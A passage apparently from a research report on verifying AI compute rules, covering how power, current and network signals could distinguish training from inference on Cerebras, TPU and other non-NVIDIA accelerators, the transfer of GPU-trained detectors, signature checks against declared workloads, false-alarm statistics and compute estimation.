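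where S is the number of stages and M is the number of portions into which the software divides the batch. With 16 stages and 64 portions, the stages are idle for 19% of the time on average. They do not all stop together. The line fills stage by stage at the start of a batch and empties in the same way at the end, so a verifier should expect power to ramp up and down rather than drop suddenly.

An inference service does not have to empty the pipeline, because new requests can enter while older ones are still in progress. Regular filling and emptying could therefore identify training on such a chip. The pattern would be weak if the number of portions, M, is large. With 1,000 portions, the idle share falls to 1.5%. On Graphcore's processor, a detector would also record frequent pauses between computing and exchanging data, but these happen in both training and inference.

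Dataflow execution could weaken another of Rahman and Tajdari's features, the correlation between power and memory readings. Intermediate results that pass directly from one operation to the next never reach the external memory, so heavy arithmetic may coincide with little memory traffic. Training must still keep some of these results for the backward pass. It also still includes the optimizer update, but if the weights are stored beside the cores, the update may finish sooner than on a GPU, and a current probe would record a shorter dip. These predictions are based on the chips' designs, and a verifier would need recordings from the chips to confirm them.

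The chipmakers' monitoring tools would help. Graphcore's gc-monitor and Tenstorrent's tt-smi report power, temperature and clock speed, and SambaNova's sntilestat shows how busy each part of the chip is. But as with NVIDIA's tools, the operator controls the software that collects the readings.

### Can inference chips train?

Some companies market chips for inference only. An inspector enforcing a rule that restricts only training could ignore these chips if they could not train models, but the maker's description is not enough to establish that. For example, Amazon sells Inferentia2 for inference and the first Trainium for training, even though both use the same core design.

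Groq's chips are a better candidate. Groq's compiler fixes the timing of every operation in advance, and its first chip has about 230 MB of on-chip memory and no external memory. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model occupy 140 GB, so holding them for inference takes about 600 chips. Based on Kundu and colleagues' figures, training the same model would take 560 to 1,120 GB, or between 2,400 and 4,900 chips, not counting space for the intermediate results of the forward pass.

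Training on such a machine would be very wasteful, but the calculation doesn't rule it out. The backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which the chip can already do. The chip's maker may not supply software for the backward pass, but an operator with enough engineers could write it. Smaller models would also need far fewer chips.

Low numerical precision is a more serious obstacle. An optimizer update usually changes a weight by a very small fraction of its value. In an 8-bit or 4-bit format, neighbouring numbers are so far apart that such a change is often rounded away, so training programs normally keep a more precise copy of the weights. A chip that handles only low-precision numbers would have trouble with the update, but the update can run on other hardware, as it does in a Cerebras cluster.

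The case for treating a chip as inference-only would be strongest if its weights were built into its circuits and could not change after manufacture. Such a chip could not train the model it contains, although it could still run that model as part of someone else's training. For other chips, independent testers with access to the low-level instructions could provide useful evidence by trying to run complete training steps and measuring how slow and expensive they were. A verifier could then decide how many of these chips an operator would need before they deserved attention. Chips that cannot train need different rules from chips that can train at ten times the cost.

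### Reinforcement learning in two places

An inference chip can also contribute to training without calculating gradients. Reinforcement learning alternates between writing answers, which a program or another model grades, and updating the weights. Writing answers is ordinary inference, so it can run on chips suited to decode while the updates run on chips suited to training. The Jais developers partly split the work this way, training mainly on Cerebras machines and running reinforcement learning on GPUs.

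Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every token the model generates, a quarter of the operations go into generation. But generation uses a chip's arithmetic capacity poorly. If it performs a tenth as many operations per second as training, it takes 20 units of chip time for every six that training takes. If all the chips have the same peak speed, about three quarters of them would be generating answers.

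An inspector at the generating site would find decode, with no backward pass or optimizer update, so a detector would be correct to label it inference. The updating site does run complete training steps, and a current probe on its chips should detect them. However, that site may have only a quarter of the machines, and its training activity will have long gaps if it waits for each new set of answers. Two inspectors who did not share their findings could report a large inference service and a small, intermittent training job.

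When answer generation and weight updates share one site, the alternation between them may show up in the site's total power over several minutes. Power would fall gradually towards the end of each generating phase, because a few long answers finish after the rest. Many developers avoid this idle time by letting generation continue with slightly outdated weights during the update, which also makes the power draw steadier.

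*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use. Ansari too argues that training and inference may become harder to tell apart, and that workload classification depends on their having distinct signatures. His reasons include heavier computing at inference time, more powerful fine-tuning, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

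These developments make it harder to decide which computing a rule should restrict. They have less effect on how differently the machines behave, since fine-tuning still involves a backward pass and an update, and generating longer answers still involves neither. Ansari presents no measurements of the convergence he predicts. Split reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because the two signatures remain distinct but appear in different buildings. Ansari's observation that classifiers become less accurate when a developer distributes training across several providers also applies to this case.

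Ansari nevertheless rates workload classification as ready for use with cooperative cloud providers. He says the Supercloud classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but it distinguished kinds of AI model from one another. Its accuracy is therefore weak support for his rating, even on GPUs.

He also discusses a possible remedy, a protected processor beside each accelerator that accounts for all of the accelerator's operations. An operator could use it to prove that a chip had not performed certain kinds of work. The design is at an early stage. A site that only generates answers for reinforcement learning could pass this test honestly, because it calculates no gradients, and the verifier would not learn from the proof where the answers went.

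*Beyond Training* (2026), which builds on Ansari's taxonomy, concludes more broadly that rules about training no longer cover the main sources of AI capability, because capability increasingly comes from the deployment stage. It assesses 20 further mechanisms for governing inference and finds that the verification mechanisms are the bottleneck in all four of its governance scenarios. If rules did cover inference, a generating site could no longer escape attention simply because it never trains, but the verifier would still need to find out that the site belonged to a training run.

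The traffic between the two sites offers a way to do this. After each update, the generating site needs the new weights, which take up 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. If updates come every ten minutes and the model generates 30 million tokens between them, the site would receive an average of 233 megabytes a second and send back about 0.1 megabytes a second of text, roughly 2,000 times less. An ordinary service also loads new weights, but not every ten minutes. Under the limit of one megabit per second that follows from Scher and Thiergart's proposal, sending the weights once would take 13 days.

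This evidence is weaker if the developer trains only a small set of added weights, as in LoRA, because the generating site then needs to receive only those weights. Collecting it also requires a meter at that site's boundary, where an inspector looking only for training might not think to put one.

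## Testing a GPU-trained detector on a different accelerator

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs to build and test their GPU detector, and a verifier would rather not repeat that work for every other chip. Training requires a backward pass and an optimizer update on any chip, so a detector that learned to recognize their effects might also work on a TPU or a wafer-scale engine. It will not work there if it instead learned how many watts a particular GPU draws.

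### Transfer between NVIDIA GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari tested transfer among their nine GPU models by building a detector from recordings on eight, testing it on the ninth, and repeating this for each model in turn. On undisguised work, the detector made no errors on eight of the nine. The exception was the B200, for which they report an accuracy of 99.4% in the text and 99.8% in the table.

Detectors built from a single GPU model did worse. Accuracy stayed above 90% when a detector built on one datacentre GPU was tested on another, but detectors built on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on datacentre GPUs. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these detectors must have made systematic errors.

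Fixed thresholds are a likely cause. The laptop GPU in the collection has 6 GB of memory, and the B200 has 192 GB. If only training jobs used more than 5 GB on the laptop, a decision tree could learn 5 GB as its threshold and then label almost every job on a B200 as training. Training made up 446 of the 983 undisguised runs, so a detector that labelled every run as training would be about 45% accurate.

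A rule based on memory use is useless when the examples come from eight GPU models, because the same memory use can occur during training on one chip and inference on another. The forest has to rely on features that work on all eight. Varied examples can help more than examples from the chip being tested. A detector built and tested on the laptop GPU alone was 95.1% accurate, while one built from the other eight models classified every laptop window correctly. The second detector also had many more examples, which probably helped.

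The test on a ninth GPU was easier than a real inspection would be. Rahman and Tajdari ran each program about nine times on average, often on several GPUs, so the detector's training data probably included most of the ninth GPU's programs running on other chips. They do not report a test in which both the chip and the program were new.

The nine GPUs span four generations, but NVIDIA makes all of them. They share a basic design and run the same kind of software, and NVIDIA's library defines the nine readings in the same way for each. The main accuracy figure rests on 26,496 windows, but whether it can be expected to hold for a new kind of chip depends on how many kinds the researchers sampled. They have good evidence about how the detector would perform on another NVIDIA GPU, but almost none about chips from other makers.

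### New jobs on the same GPU model

Gargiulo and Kulp measured one H200 and state that transfer to other devices and architectures "remains to be established". Later recordings from the same GPU model suggest that even a change of job can cause problems for a detector. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings. One used only recordings of undisguised work, and the other, called hardened, also used recordings of disguised training. Kimpson then applied both to new recordings of a language model with 168 million weights, whereas the models in the original recordings had at least 4 billion.

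Both detectors recognised all the ordinary training and flagged none of the decode. The hardened detector labelled every prefill window as training, while the other did so for only 2.4%.

Differences in equipment could explain part of this. Kimpson sampled the current more slowly and without the filter that normally removes high-frequency interference. The rebuilt detectors were also less accurate than the originals, at about 91% instead of 97% on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings. But Kimpson also made 300 new recordings to the same design, using the same GPU and probe as for the small model. A detector built from these had an F1 score of 0.933 on recordings of the same design, and it still flagged all of the small model's prefill.

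In that case the chip and the sensor were the same, so the jobs or the recording sessions must have caused the difference. A detector may therefore fail on a TPU because of the job, and testers can attribute the failure to the chip only if the GPU and TPU jobs match.

### What researchers have measured on other chips

A search of preprints in late 2026 found no published test of a training detector on a non-NVIDIA accelerator. Rahman and Tajdari leave AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon chips to future work.

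The closest work, *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), groups jobs by their power use so that operators can choose a suitable limit on a GPU's clock speed. It divides each power reading by the chip's rated power, counts how often the result falls into each of a series of bands, and groups jobs with similar counts. In tests that left out one of 11 jobs at a time, its predictions were off by 4% on average. The paper's recording of Llama 3.1 8B on an AMD MI300X shows clearly different power use in prefill and decode. Power use therefore contains information about the job on an AMD GPU too, but *Minos* does not try to separate training from inference.

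Other researchers have measured training on non-NVIDIA chips without building a detector. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) includes a power trace from training a 13-billion-parameter model on AMD's MI250. Power peaks were up to 25% higher when the chips computed and exchanged data at the same time, so the signal depends on this programming choice as well as on the hardware. *Performance and Power* (2024) reports the energy used to train an image classifier on AMD and Graphcore chips. Such measurements could help in designing a detector, but a verifier also needs recordings of permitted work to measure the detector's false alarm rate.

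*The xPU-athalon* (2026) compares the power that six accelerators drew while running inference on Llama 3.1 8B. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 drew 50 to 60% as much power in decode as in prefill, and SambaNova's chip drew about 75%. A Cerebras CS-3 drew the same power in both, as its fast memory suggested it would. Low power is therefore a poor sign of decode on Cerebras's wafer-scale chip, and a detector that had learned this sign from NVIDIA GPUs could mistake decode there for prefill or training. Public power traces of Cerebras hardware cover inference but not training.

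Readings with the same name can also measure different things. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) finds that AMD's averaged power readings smooth out short changes that are visible in power calculated from the energy counter. On AMD's MI300A, the power reading covers the CPU, GPU and memory together, so a detector that received it in place of an NVIDIA power reading would be using a different quantity.

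### Which signals carry over

The table compares the main GPU signals with what a verifier should expect on a Cerebras wafer-scale engine in weight-streaming mode and on a TPU-type chip. M marks effects measured on hardware, and I marks those inferred from the design or calculated from published figures.

| Signal on a GPU | Physical cause | Wafer-scale engine | TPU-type chip | Likely substitute |
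|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power in decode (M) | Multipliers wait for memory (M) | Absent: decode and prefill draw equal power (M) | Probably present (I) | Wafer: pattern of traffic over time (I) |
| Step cadence in power (M) | Chips wait for one another's gradients (M) | Weaker, and slower for large models (I) | Present (M) | Longer recordings; rhythm of weight traffic (I) |
| Dip during the optimizer update (M) | Memory bandwidth limits the update (I) | Update runs on separate servers; wafer may pause briefly (I) | Probably present (I) | Wafer: sensors on the weight servers (I) |
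| Memory use climbs, then levels off (M) | Gradients and stored results fill the memory (I) | Absent: these data build up mainly off the wafer (I) | Single jump when the program loads (I) | Wafer: memory use of the weight servers (I) |
| Power and memory activity vary together (M) | Each step drives both on one schedule (I) | No separate memory to read (I) | Possibly present (I) | Power compared with link traffic (I) |
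| Heavy two-way traffic between copies of the model (I) | Copies exchange gradients (I) | Present, with the weights added (I) | Present, but mixed with other traffic (I) | Byte counts on the right links (I) |
| More energy per token (I) | Backward pass adds arithmetic (I) | Present (I) | Present (I) | Energy meter and a trusted token count (I) |

Only two of the 14 entries for the other accelerators are based on measurements. The evidence for the TPU's step cadence is the power swings that Gan and Ranganathan measured at Google and reduced by changing the TPU compiler. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) also lists high power swings during synchronised training among the challenges for Google's TPU racks.

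*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded power fluctuations consistent with synchronised steps during fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model on several GPU machines. This supports the physical basis of the power tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, although the tracker's detection rates still come from simulation.

Even where the cadence persists, the size of the power swings will differ between accelerators. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) reports that a GPU's power can fall close to its idle level during communication, so idle power limits the size of the swing. *The xPU-athalon* puts idle power at 20% of rated power for the A100, H100 and MI300, 30% for Gaudi and 40% for SambaNova's chip. Power draw during a synchronised run could therefore swing by up to 80% of rated power on the NVIDIA GPUs, but by no more than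 60% on SambaNova's chip.

Power controls can also distort the rhythm. Makhija describes TPU racks that can limit their power within 15 milliseconds and, once they do, keep it limited for 120 seconds. A detector built on GPUs without such a control might mistake this two-minute change for a different job.

### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could resolve most of this uncertainty by running the same jobs on GPUs and on the new accelerator. For each AI model, they would record training, prefill, and decode, both with few users and with many. Training and inference should use the same batch size wherever the hardware allows, as in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. The test should also include permitted jobs with a regular rhythm, such as processing stored documents in equal batches. Even unusual hardware can run non-AI jobs. For example, researchers have already written physics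 simulations for Cerebras machines.

Some of these recordings must come from a cluster, because the step cadence depends mainly on chips waiting for one another. The sensors should be identical on both machines. Otherwise, as in Kimpson's comparison, a difference in measuring equipment could be mistaken for a difference between chips.

Testing the detector on an AMD GPU before a TPU would also help researchers explain a failure, because an AMD GPU has a different maker from an NVIDIA GPU but a similar design. If the detector works on the AMD GPU and fails on the TPU, the architecture is a more likely cause than the maker's software or sensors.

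The researchers should then hold out whole AI models and whole device types, first separately and then together. They could train a detector on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and two generations of TPU, and test it on a new AI model running on a third TPU generation. They should also leave out one maker at a time, since the verifier may encounter a chip from a company that is not in the collection. Evidence for wafer-scale engines will remain limited because Cerebras has released only three generations.

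#### Moved, rescaled or refitted

The test should report results separately for three versions of the detector. The simplest is the GPU detector with nothing changed, including its threshold. If this version works, a verifier can use it on the new chip immediately. Rahman and Tajdari's detector may not run on some chips because it needs power readings, which are not among the main readings listed for Google's and Amazon's tools. The verifier would have to measure power with its own meter. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector needs only a current probe.

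A rescaled detector keeps its decision rules but receives readings adjusted to the new chip. For power, one could use

relative power = (P − P_idle) / (P_max − P_idle)

where P is the current reading, P_idle the power of the idle chip and P_max its rated maximum. A verifier could find the idle power during a short visit, without any examples of training on the new hardware. The figures in *The xPU-athalon* suggest that this would help only partly. Decode comes out at 0.38 to 0.50 on the NVIDIA GPUs, 0.58 on SambaNova's chip and 0.75 on AMD's MI300. On the CS-3, no adjustment of this kind can separate decode from prefill, because the two draw equal power.

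The signal's time axis may also need rescaling, because large Cerebras runs repeat their steps more slowly than many GPU runs. Gargiulo and Kulp's features ignore the signal's absolute size but depend on its frequencies.

A refitted detector learns new rules from labelled recordings on the new accelerator. If only the refitted detector works, the signal exists on that accelerator, but the verifier must collect examples of training on it. The researchers should report how accuracy grows with the number of examples, because that determines how many the verifier needs. If refitting also fails, the sensor probably does not pick up enough of the difference between training and other workloads, and the verifier should measure something else, such as traffic on the links.

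#### Fixing the false-alarm rate

Researchers should compare all three versions of the detector at the same false-alarm rate, chosen before anyone sees the test results, because a detector can catch more training by flagging more of everything. They can run permitted work on the new chip and set each version's threshold so that, say, 1% of those recordings exceed it. They then count false alarms and missed training on separate recordings. For the unchanged detector, they should also report results at the original threshold.

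Kimpson set thresholds this way at 5% and found that one forest gave a score of exactly zero to 98.8% of the permitted windows used for calibration, so its threshold was also zero. Any window that the forest's first stage classified as AI work was then flagged if even one of the 500 trees in the second stage voted for training. A slight change in the permitted work could have set off many false alarms, and no one could have seen this risk from the false-alarm rate alone.

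Confirming a low false-alarm rate also requires many recordings of permitted work. If a detector raises no alarm in n independent recordings, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore requires about 300 recordings without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000. Windows cut from one long run are too similar to count as independent. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor raised no alarm in 0.475 hours of decode, but its false-alarm rate could still be about six an hour.

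### How overall accuracy can hide missed training

Suppose that researchers test a GPU-trained detector on a new accelerator with 950 recordings of inference and 50 of training. The detector wrongly flags ten of the inference recordings and finds ten of the training recordings. It classifies 950 of the 1,000 recordings correctly but misses 80% of the training recordings. Its accuracy of 95% is the same as that of a detector that never flags anything.

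The researchers should therefore report the share of training detected and the share of permitted work flagged separately. Averaging the two classes' accuracies, instead of counting all recordings together, would also expose the problem. By that measure, the detector in the example would score about 59%, and the one that never raises an alarm would score 50%.

Each kind of job also needs a separate result, because a common kind can hide errors on a rare one. This happened when Kimpson tested the hardened detector. To pass an initial check, it had to flag at least 80% of the training windows and no more than 20% of the permitted ones. The permitted work consisted of 850 decode windows and 170 prefill windows. The detector flagged none of the decode windows and all of the prefill windows, a combined rate of 16.7%, and passed. With 510 decode windows instead of 850, the rate would have been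 25% and the same detector would have failed.

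## Recording permitted workloads on the accelerator itself

A verifier who moves a detector from GPUs to another accelerator needs examples of training on the new chip, at least to test the detector and perhaps to rebuild it. Alternatively, the verifier can build a detector without examples of training by recording the operator's declared jobs on the machine it will monitor and later flagging anything that looks different.

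### Comparing a machine with its own past

Scher and Thiergart describe both approaches. By default, one country would run many kinds of jobs on its own chips, train a classifier on the labelled recordings, and apply it to another country's data centres. They expect this to be fragile because the other country may use different AI models, different software or chips of its own design, and may accept slower training if that fools the classifier.

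In their alternative, an inspector first gets temporary access to the code and confirms that the machine is running, say, inference with Llama 3 70B on 128 H100s. Meanwhile, the inspector records measurements such as power draw and network traffic, which serve as the job's signature. The inspector then gives up access to the code and checks only that later readings stay close to the signature. If they don't, or if the operator's usual jobs change, the inspector reviews the code again.

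Kimpson calls this a signature check. It suits unfamiliar hardware because the detector doesn't have to transfer from one chip to another, and the verifier can build it without any power traces of training on a wafer-scale engine. It should also be harder to evade, since hidden training would have to resemble a particular declared job, not just look unlike training. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) applies the same principle to embedded devices, using a neural network trained only on power traces of normal operation.

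This requires the operator to give inspectors access to its code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until the secrets they have seen are out of date. The operator could also use harmless data while the inspectors record, because a model should affect the chips in much the same way whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity.

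Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which the verifier records the permitted jobs on its own, similar hardware. The operator then cannot interfere with the recording, but the signatures have to transfer between machines. Some evidence suggests that this could work for identical chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* repeated its energy measurements on three more A100s of the same model, and the results agreed to within 2 to 3%. A verifier would still need its own wafer-scale engine or TPU cluster, and permission to run the operator's AI models there.

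### A test on one H200

Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check with off-chip sensors and published one in November 2026. Kimpson used a current probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's to record 23.4 hours of current from a single NVIDIA H200, at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI jobs used the same 168-million-weight language model that Kimpson had used to test the rebuilt GPU detectors. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The other recordings contained ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI jobs.

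Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and summarised each in 25 features that do not depend on the signal's absolute size. An isolation forest then measured how unusual each window was. This is a one-class model, so it learns from only one kind of example. Kimpson built its 500 trees from 680 windows of declared work: 340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idle time.

Each tree takes a sample of these windows, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It repeats this many times, so that the groups become smaller and smaller. An unusual window soon ends up alone, because few others resemble it. Its score is

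s = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of splits, across all trees, that it takes to separate the window from the others, and c is the number expected on average for a sample of that size. A window that needs the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and more unusual windows score higher.

Kimpson set the threshold for a suspicious score using separate recordings from another day, half decode and half idle time. The threshold was 0.629, the score that 5% of the windows in those recordings exceeded. With the software's default sample of 256 windows per tree, c is about 10.2, so the check flags windows that take fewer than about 6.9 splits to separate. The reference consists of the recordings used to build the forest and those used to set the threshold.

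For continuous monitoring, a new five-second window starts every second. An alarm begins when the check flags three out of five consecutive windows, and ends after five unflagged windows in a row.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, disguised or not, although the forest was fitted without any examples of training workloads. On a day that Kimpson had set aside for testing, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. That day's recordings included 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began, probably because of the previous episode. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor also detected all 188 episodes when Kimpson changed the alarm rule or set the threshold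 so that between 1% and 10% of declared windows exceeded it.

Kimpson's test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. Less than half an hour was decode and none was prefill, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy server. Even the idle rate of about 0.12 false alarms an hour would be a burden in a large facility, since 1,000 chips would raise about 120 an hour. A verifier could require several chips to raise an alarm together, since a large training run needs many of them, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

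A conventional classifier did about as well on the same test. Kimpson built it from recordings of declared work, training and disguises on the same GPU, so it avoided the transfer failures that affect classifiers moved between jobs or chips. It also found all 188 episodes, but it flagged 1.5% of decode windows and raised three false alarms in half an hour of decode, while the signature check raised none. Leaving training out of the signature check's examples therefore did not make it less accurate on this GPU.

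The signature check still depended on some knowledge of training, because Kimpson adapted its 25 features from those that Gargiulo and Kulp chose to separate training from inference on an H200. On a machine where training affects the current differently, these features might barely change, and the forest would classify training as normal.

The margin between permitted and hidden work was also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI windows between 0.66 and 0.71. In the hidden run that most resembled declared work, the lowest window score was 0.658. The threshold could have fallen anywhere between 0.545 and 0.641, depending on which threshold recordings Kimpson counted. A service with dozens of models and constantly changing demand would have more varied declared work, which could eliminate that margin.

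The disguises were not designed to defeat this detector, and they did not include the one that reduced detection most in earlier studies. The detection rates for individual windows come from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method. Only the false-alarm rates and continuous-monitoring results come from the separate test day.

### When the reference is wrong

The verifier records the reference on a machine the operator controls, so the reference may be incomplete or corrupt. Kimpson altered the reference in several ways to find out how the monitor would fail.

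Leaving out a declared job causes false alarms. When the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. When only prefill was missing from the forest's examples, the check flagged every prefill window. A monitor like this is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing job. One forest can cover several jobs, so the verifier does not need a separate detector for each.

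Other faults cause the monitor to miss hidden training without raising alarms on declared work, so it appears to be working well. This can happen if the operator trains a model during the recording, or if the verifier makes a mistake when assembling the reference. In one of Kimpson's tests, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work. A verifier therefore can't take a lack of alarms as evidence that the operator is complying.

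#### Witnessed recordings

The main safeguard is for inspectors to witness the recording and make sure that only the declared job is running. Kimpson compares the reference to the template in nuclear warhead verification, which is a warhead known to be genuine that inspectors compare others against. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every such measurement depends on the template's authenticity. It suggests that inspectors visit a random launch facility unannounced and select a random warhead from a missile on active duty. Data centre inspectors could also arrive unannounced and choose the machines at random.

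However, witnessing a computation is harder than guarding an object. Scher and Thiergart do not know how much access inspectors would need, and warn that inspectors may find it difficult to be sure they are seeing the real code. Network records could provide a further check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that timestamps all traffic entering or leaving a data centre and computes a short digital fingerprint of it. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match this traffic. If the gateway were already running during the recording, inspectors could confirm afterwards that the machines had processed the requests they were supposed to. The design is only schematic so far.

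#### Recordings from several days

The same job can look different from one day to the next. Kimpson built references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. On average, these references flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. Even two runs that followed the same procedure two days apart flagged 22% of each other's windows.

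The check was much more stable with the full reference, which combined recordings from several days. Across five decode runs it flagged five of 850 windows, each the first in its run. Three of those runs were part of the reference, which made them an easy test, but the two runs from the test day gave a similar result. The share of idle windows flagged varied more, from 0.1% on one day to 9% the next.

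#### Permitted jobs and known training as tests

Before relying on the monitor, the verifier should run it on recordings of every declared job that were not used to build it. This can expose a job that is missing from the reference or that varies more than expected. The verifier should also check that every job used to set the threshold is among the forest's examples.

Known training runs test for the opposite problem, a monitor that misses training. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training windows, while one that had failed silently flagged 0.17% of them, so one known training run would have exposed the fault. But some faulty monitors still flagged ordinary training and missed training that looked more like the declared work. The verifier therefore needs examples of training, though only to test the monitor, and some of them must resemble the declared work as closely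 as a violator's training might.

### A proposed procedure for wafer-scale and TPU clusters

No one has published a test of a signature check on a wafer-scale engine or a TPU, so the procedure below is a proposal based on Kimpson's results and on how these machines work.

#### Where to put the sensors

The best place to measure current on a Cerebras CS-3 is the 50-volt lines that feed the wafer, because a sensor on the cabinet's supply would also measure the current drawn by the cooling system. In the first-generation CS-1, according to the hardware news site TechPowerUp, cooling used 4 of the machine's 20 kilowatts and the chip used 15. Staff can replace the CS-3's redundant power supplies while the machine runs, which may shift the load between lines, so the verifier should measure every line and add up the readings.

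The newer CS-4 may be harder to measure. Cerebras combines the wafer, power conversion, cooling and network connections in one compact module, which may leave no accessible point close to the wafer. The verifier would then have to measure the module's input, or have sensors installed during manufacture.

Kimpson's probe misses slow changes in current, so a sensor that also measures steady current would be safer for machines whose training steps take several seconds.

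The verifier should also measure traffic on the twelve Ethernet links and the power drawn by the weight servers, which together would form the signature. The sensor on the wafer is still needed, because sensors on the weight servers alone could miss a training job run in pipelined mode, a mode that ALCF documentation lists for its cluster.

In a TPU cluster, the verifier could measure the current to each board or, at lower cost, to each rack, though a rack's total could hide a job that uses only a few chips. As a compromise, the verifier could put sensors on every rack and on a random sample of boards. It could also run the power tracker from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* on the rack readings, setting the tracker's threshold from the same recordings of permitted work.

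The windows have to be longer than Kimpson's five seconds because steps in the large Jais run could take 28 seconds. A one-minute window would hold about two steps. If the alarm delay grew in proportion to the window, it would be about 36 seconds, which hardly matters when a run lasts for weeks.

#### Which jobs to record

The reference has to cover every workload the operator declares. On Cerebras machines this will often be decode, since *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes OpenAI's contract as aimed at fast responses from reasoning models with long outputs. The verifier should record each model at several load levels, from few users to many, and should also record prefill if the wafers run it. When several wafers share a model, each runs different layers, so the verifier should record every wafer.

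The recordings should include brief or infrequent activities that are easy to overlook, such as starting a job, loading weights, moving caches, running diagnostics and recovering from a failure. The flagged windows at the start of Kimpson's decode runs suggest that even an ordinary start can look unusual. On TPUs, the recordings should also include periods when the rack is limiting its own power.

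Harmless test data may not be enough on a wafer-scale engine. Its cores skip multiplications by zero, so its power draw could depend on what users ask. Inspectors should record power signatures for several kinds of prompts and check whether they differ before assuming that one kind represents the rest.

The recordings need not take long. Kimpson's runs of decode and prefill lasted about 14 minutes each, so ten models at three levels of demand would take seven hours, or 28 hours if the verifier repeated everything on four days. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes longer, because the verifier needs about three days of permitted work without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that a machine raises fewer than one false alarm a day. Someone also has to witness that work, because otherwise nobody could know whether an alarm was false.

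Known training runs are especially important on these machines because no one has yet shown that the sensors would detect training on them. The operator would have to do a few short training runs under supervision, and the agreement would have to permit them.

The procedure works best at sites that have declared no training. If the operator is allowed to train small models, the reference has to include recordings of that training, and the monitor may then classify larger or unapproved runs as normal. An agreement could avoid this by confining permitted training to separate machines, which the verifier would monitor in another way.

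#### When to record again

Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors return when the operator's jobs change substantially or the readings no longer match. On TPUs and other accelerators that run compiled programs, a new compiler version can count as a substantial change. A new AI model, batch size, number format or power limit could also alter the signature, as could replacing the power supply or wafer.

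After a software update, inspectors could run a few known jobs, both permitted and prohibited, before deciding whether to record a new reference. If the monitor accepts the permitted jobs and flags the prohibited ones, the old reference is probably still usable. Otherwise, inspectors should repeat the recordings under the same supervision as before.

They should also return at fixed intervals, perhaps monthly at first. Kimpson's recordings cover only a few days, so nobody knows whether a signature stays stable for months. Each visit may require access to the code, and an operator that updates its software every week might find that unacceptable.

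### What an alarm means

The forest is fitted only to declared work, so an alarm indicates undeclared work but not necessarily training. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI jobs. It also flagged every window of a run that carried out training steps and discarded the results. The scores of training and non-AI work overlap, so a higher score does not indicate training.

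Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The verifier could check the other sensors first. On a Cerebras cluster, for example, a regular outgoing data stream as large as the model would point to training. A classifier could also help, if researchers have tested it on that kind of machine. If the cause remains unclear, inspectors would have to examine the code. Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access inspectors should get and how often.

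This arrangement requires the operator to declare every job in advance. That is realistic for a data centre that serves a few AI models, but much less so for a cloud provider whose customers run whatever they like, because almost every new customer would set off an alarm.

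## Estimating how much compute a training run used

Once a verifier has proof that a machine is training a model, it must still estimate how many operations the run used to tell whether the run crosses a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. Training a small model for an afternoon involves the same steps as training a frontier model for months, namely forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates. The verifier can start its estimate from either the hardware or the model.

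### Two estimates

The hardware estimate is

C = N × t × F × u

where C is the number of operations, N the number of devices, t the length of the run in seconds, F the peak speed of one device and u its utilisation, the share of that peak it sustains on average. An inspector can count the devices, and sensors can show when the run started and stopped. The peak speed usually comes from the maker's data sheet. Somebody has to measure the utilisation or guess it.

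The model estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in training, counting repeated tokens each time. The six covers the forward and backward passes, as in the formula for step time on a Cerebras cluster. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which matters more for long texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, P should include only the weights that each token uses.

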